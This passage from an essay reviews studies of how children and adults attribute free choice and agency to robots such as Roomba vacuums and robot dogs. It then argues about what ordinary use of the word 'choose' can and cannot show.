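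A later paper, *Constrained Choice* (2021), also included adults. When nothing moral was at stake, children again attributed similar amounts of free choice to the robot and the human child, while adults attributed more to the human. When someone might get hurt, both age groups thought the robot's actions were more constrained. The adults also didn't expect the robot to give up on a broken game it was programmed to play.

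The difference between children and adults seems to develop during primary school. Flanagan and Kushnir describe a study that asked children about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, among other things. The experimenters said that its program made it clean the bedroom, then asked whether it could choose to clean the kitchen instead. Children aged four to seven were more likely to say yes than those aged eight to eleven, who more often thought the program limited what it could do. Flanagan and Kushnir know of no research on what children think programming is. If younger children think it is something like being told what to do, they could reasonably conclude that the robot can disobey.

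The way a robot moves also affects how children see it. Five- and seven-year-olds credited a robot dog with more feelings when it moved by itself than when someone operated it by remote control. Children aged eight to twelve found a ball-shaped robot more lifelike when it moved in response to their own movements. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* adds that preschoolers can learn to treat a remote control as a sign that a moving robot isn't an agent. Such a robot is much like Frankfurt's spider, whose legs someone else moves with strings.

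Adults' answers depend heavily on the question. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, people rated a humanoid robot's behaviour as no less intentional overall than a human's, and only slightly less under the actor's control. Yet according to Thellman et al. (2026), people asked outright whether a robot has a mind tend to say no. Adults also tend not to attribute free will to a robot described as calculating or following a program, and are more willing to do so if it is described as having experiences and mental abilities.

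Some evidence suggests that talking this way about machines is more than a careless habit that people drop when they think about it. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* cites several studies in which people were reluctant at first to treat machines as like humans, but became more willing after further thought.

### What usage can prove

These experiments test what makes people see a thing as an agent or say that it chose. The cues can be present when nothing in the display is choosing. Heider and Simmel decided where the big triangle would go, and the infants' disc took the short way because somebody had animated it to. The cues can also be missing when someone does choose, as when a man sitting still on a bench decides not to go to his brother's wedding.

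Someone could reply that "choose" has no meaning apart from the way people use it. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. People later began to use it for machines, and nobody now thinks this is a mistake. If adults who fully understood robot vacuum cleaners still said, and meant, that one chose to start in the kitchen, a philosopher who insisted that only minds can choose would be using the word with a different meaning.

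This reply is right that philosophers can't simply announce what "choose" means. But people's use of a word includes the occasions when they take it back. Suppose a billiard ball swerves round a block and drops into a pocket. Someone watching might say it was determined to get in. If the player then lifts the cloth and shows a magnet on a moving arm, the onlooker will probably stop saying so, or say it only as a joke. The ball's path hasn't changed, so the onlooker was treating the swerve as evidence of something else, and that something else is part of what the word means. The older children who stop saying a Roomba can choose once they take its program into account may be doing the same.

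People can also use a word without meaning it literally. Thellman et al. give the example of saying that Donald Duck *thinks* the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes. The sentence makes sense, but no one who says it believes that Donald Duck has thoughts. A questionnaire that only records how strongly people agree that a robot acted intentionally doesn't show whether they mean it literally.

Even if everyone agrees on how to use a word, they can be wrong about the facts. In the seventeenth century, many people agreed on what "witch" meant and on which of their neighbours were witches, but none of the neighbours had magical powers. If people who say that Mary "could have" stayed on the stool mean that the past did not determine what she would do, then whether they are right depends partly on whether determinism is true, and four-year-olds' answers can't show that it is false. If they mean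 only that she acted on her own beliefs and desires, as in the standard theory of action, we would still need to find out whether a given robot has beliefs and desires.

The experiments may be more useful for explaining why philosophers disagree. *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will* (Shepherd, 2017) discusses the idea that the psychology of concepts could explain why disputes about free will last so long, and perhaps help to resolve them. Children learn to talk about choosing mainly from people, who start their own movements, pursue goals, consider alternatives and have feelings. These features usually occur together, so speakers have rarely had to decide which of them "choose" requires. They do have to decide when they meet a robot vacuum cleaner, and young children and adults give different answers about it. A ball dropped into a box has none of these features, and four-year-olds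 already say that it had to hit the bottom.
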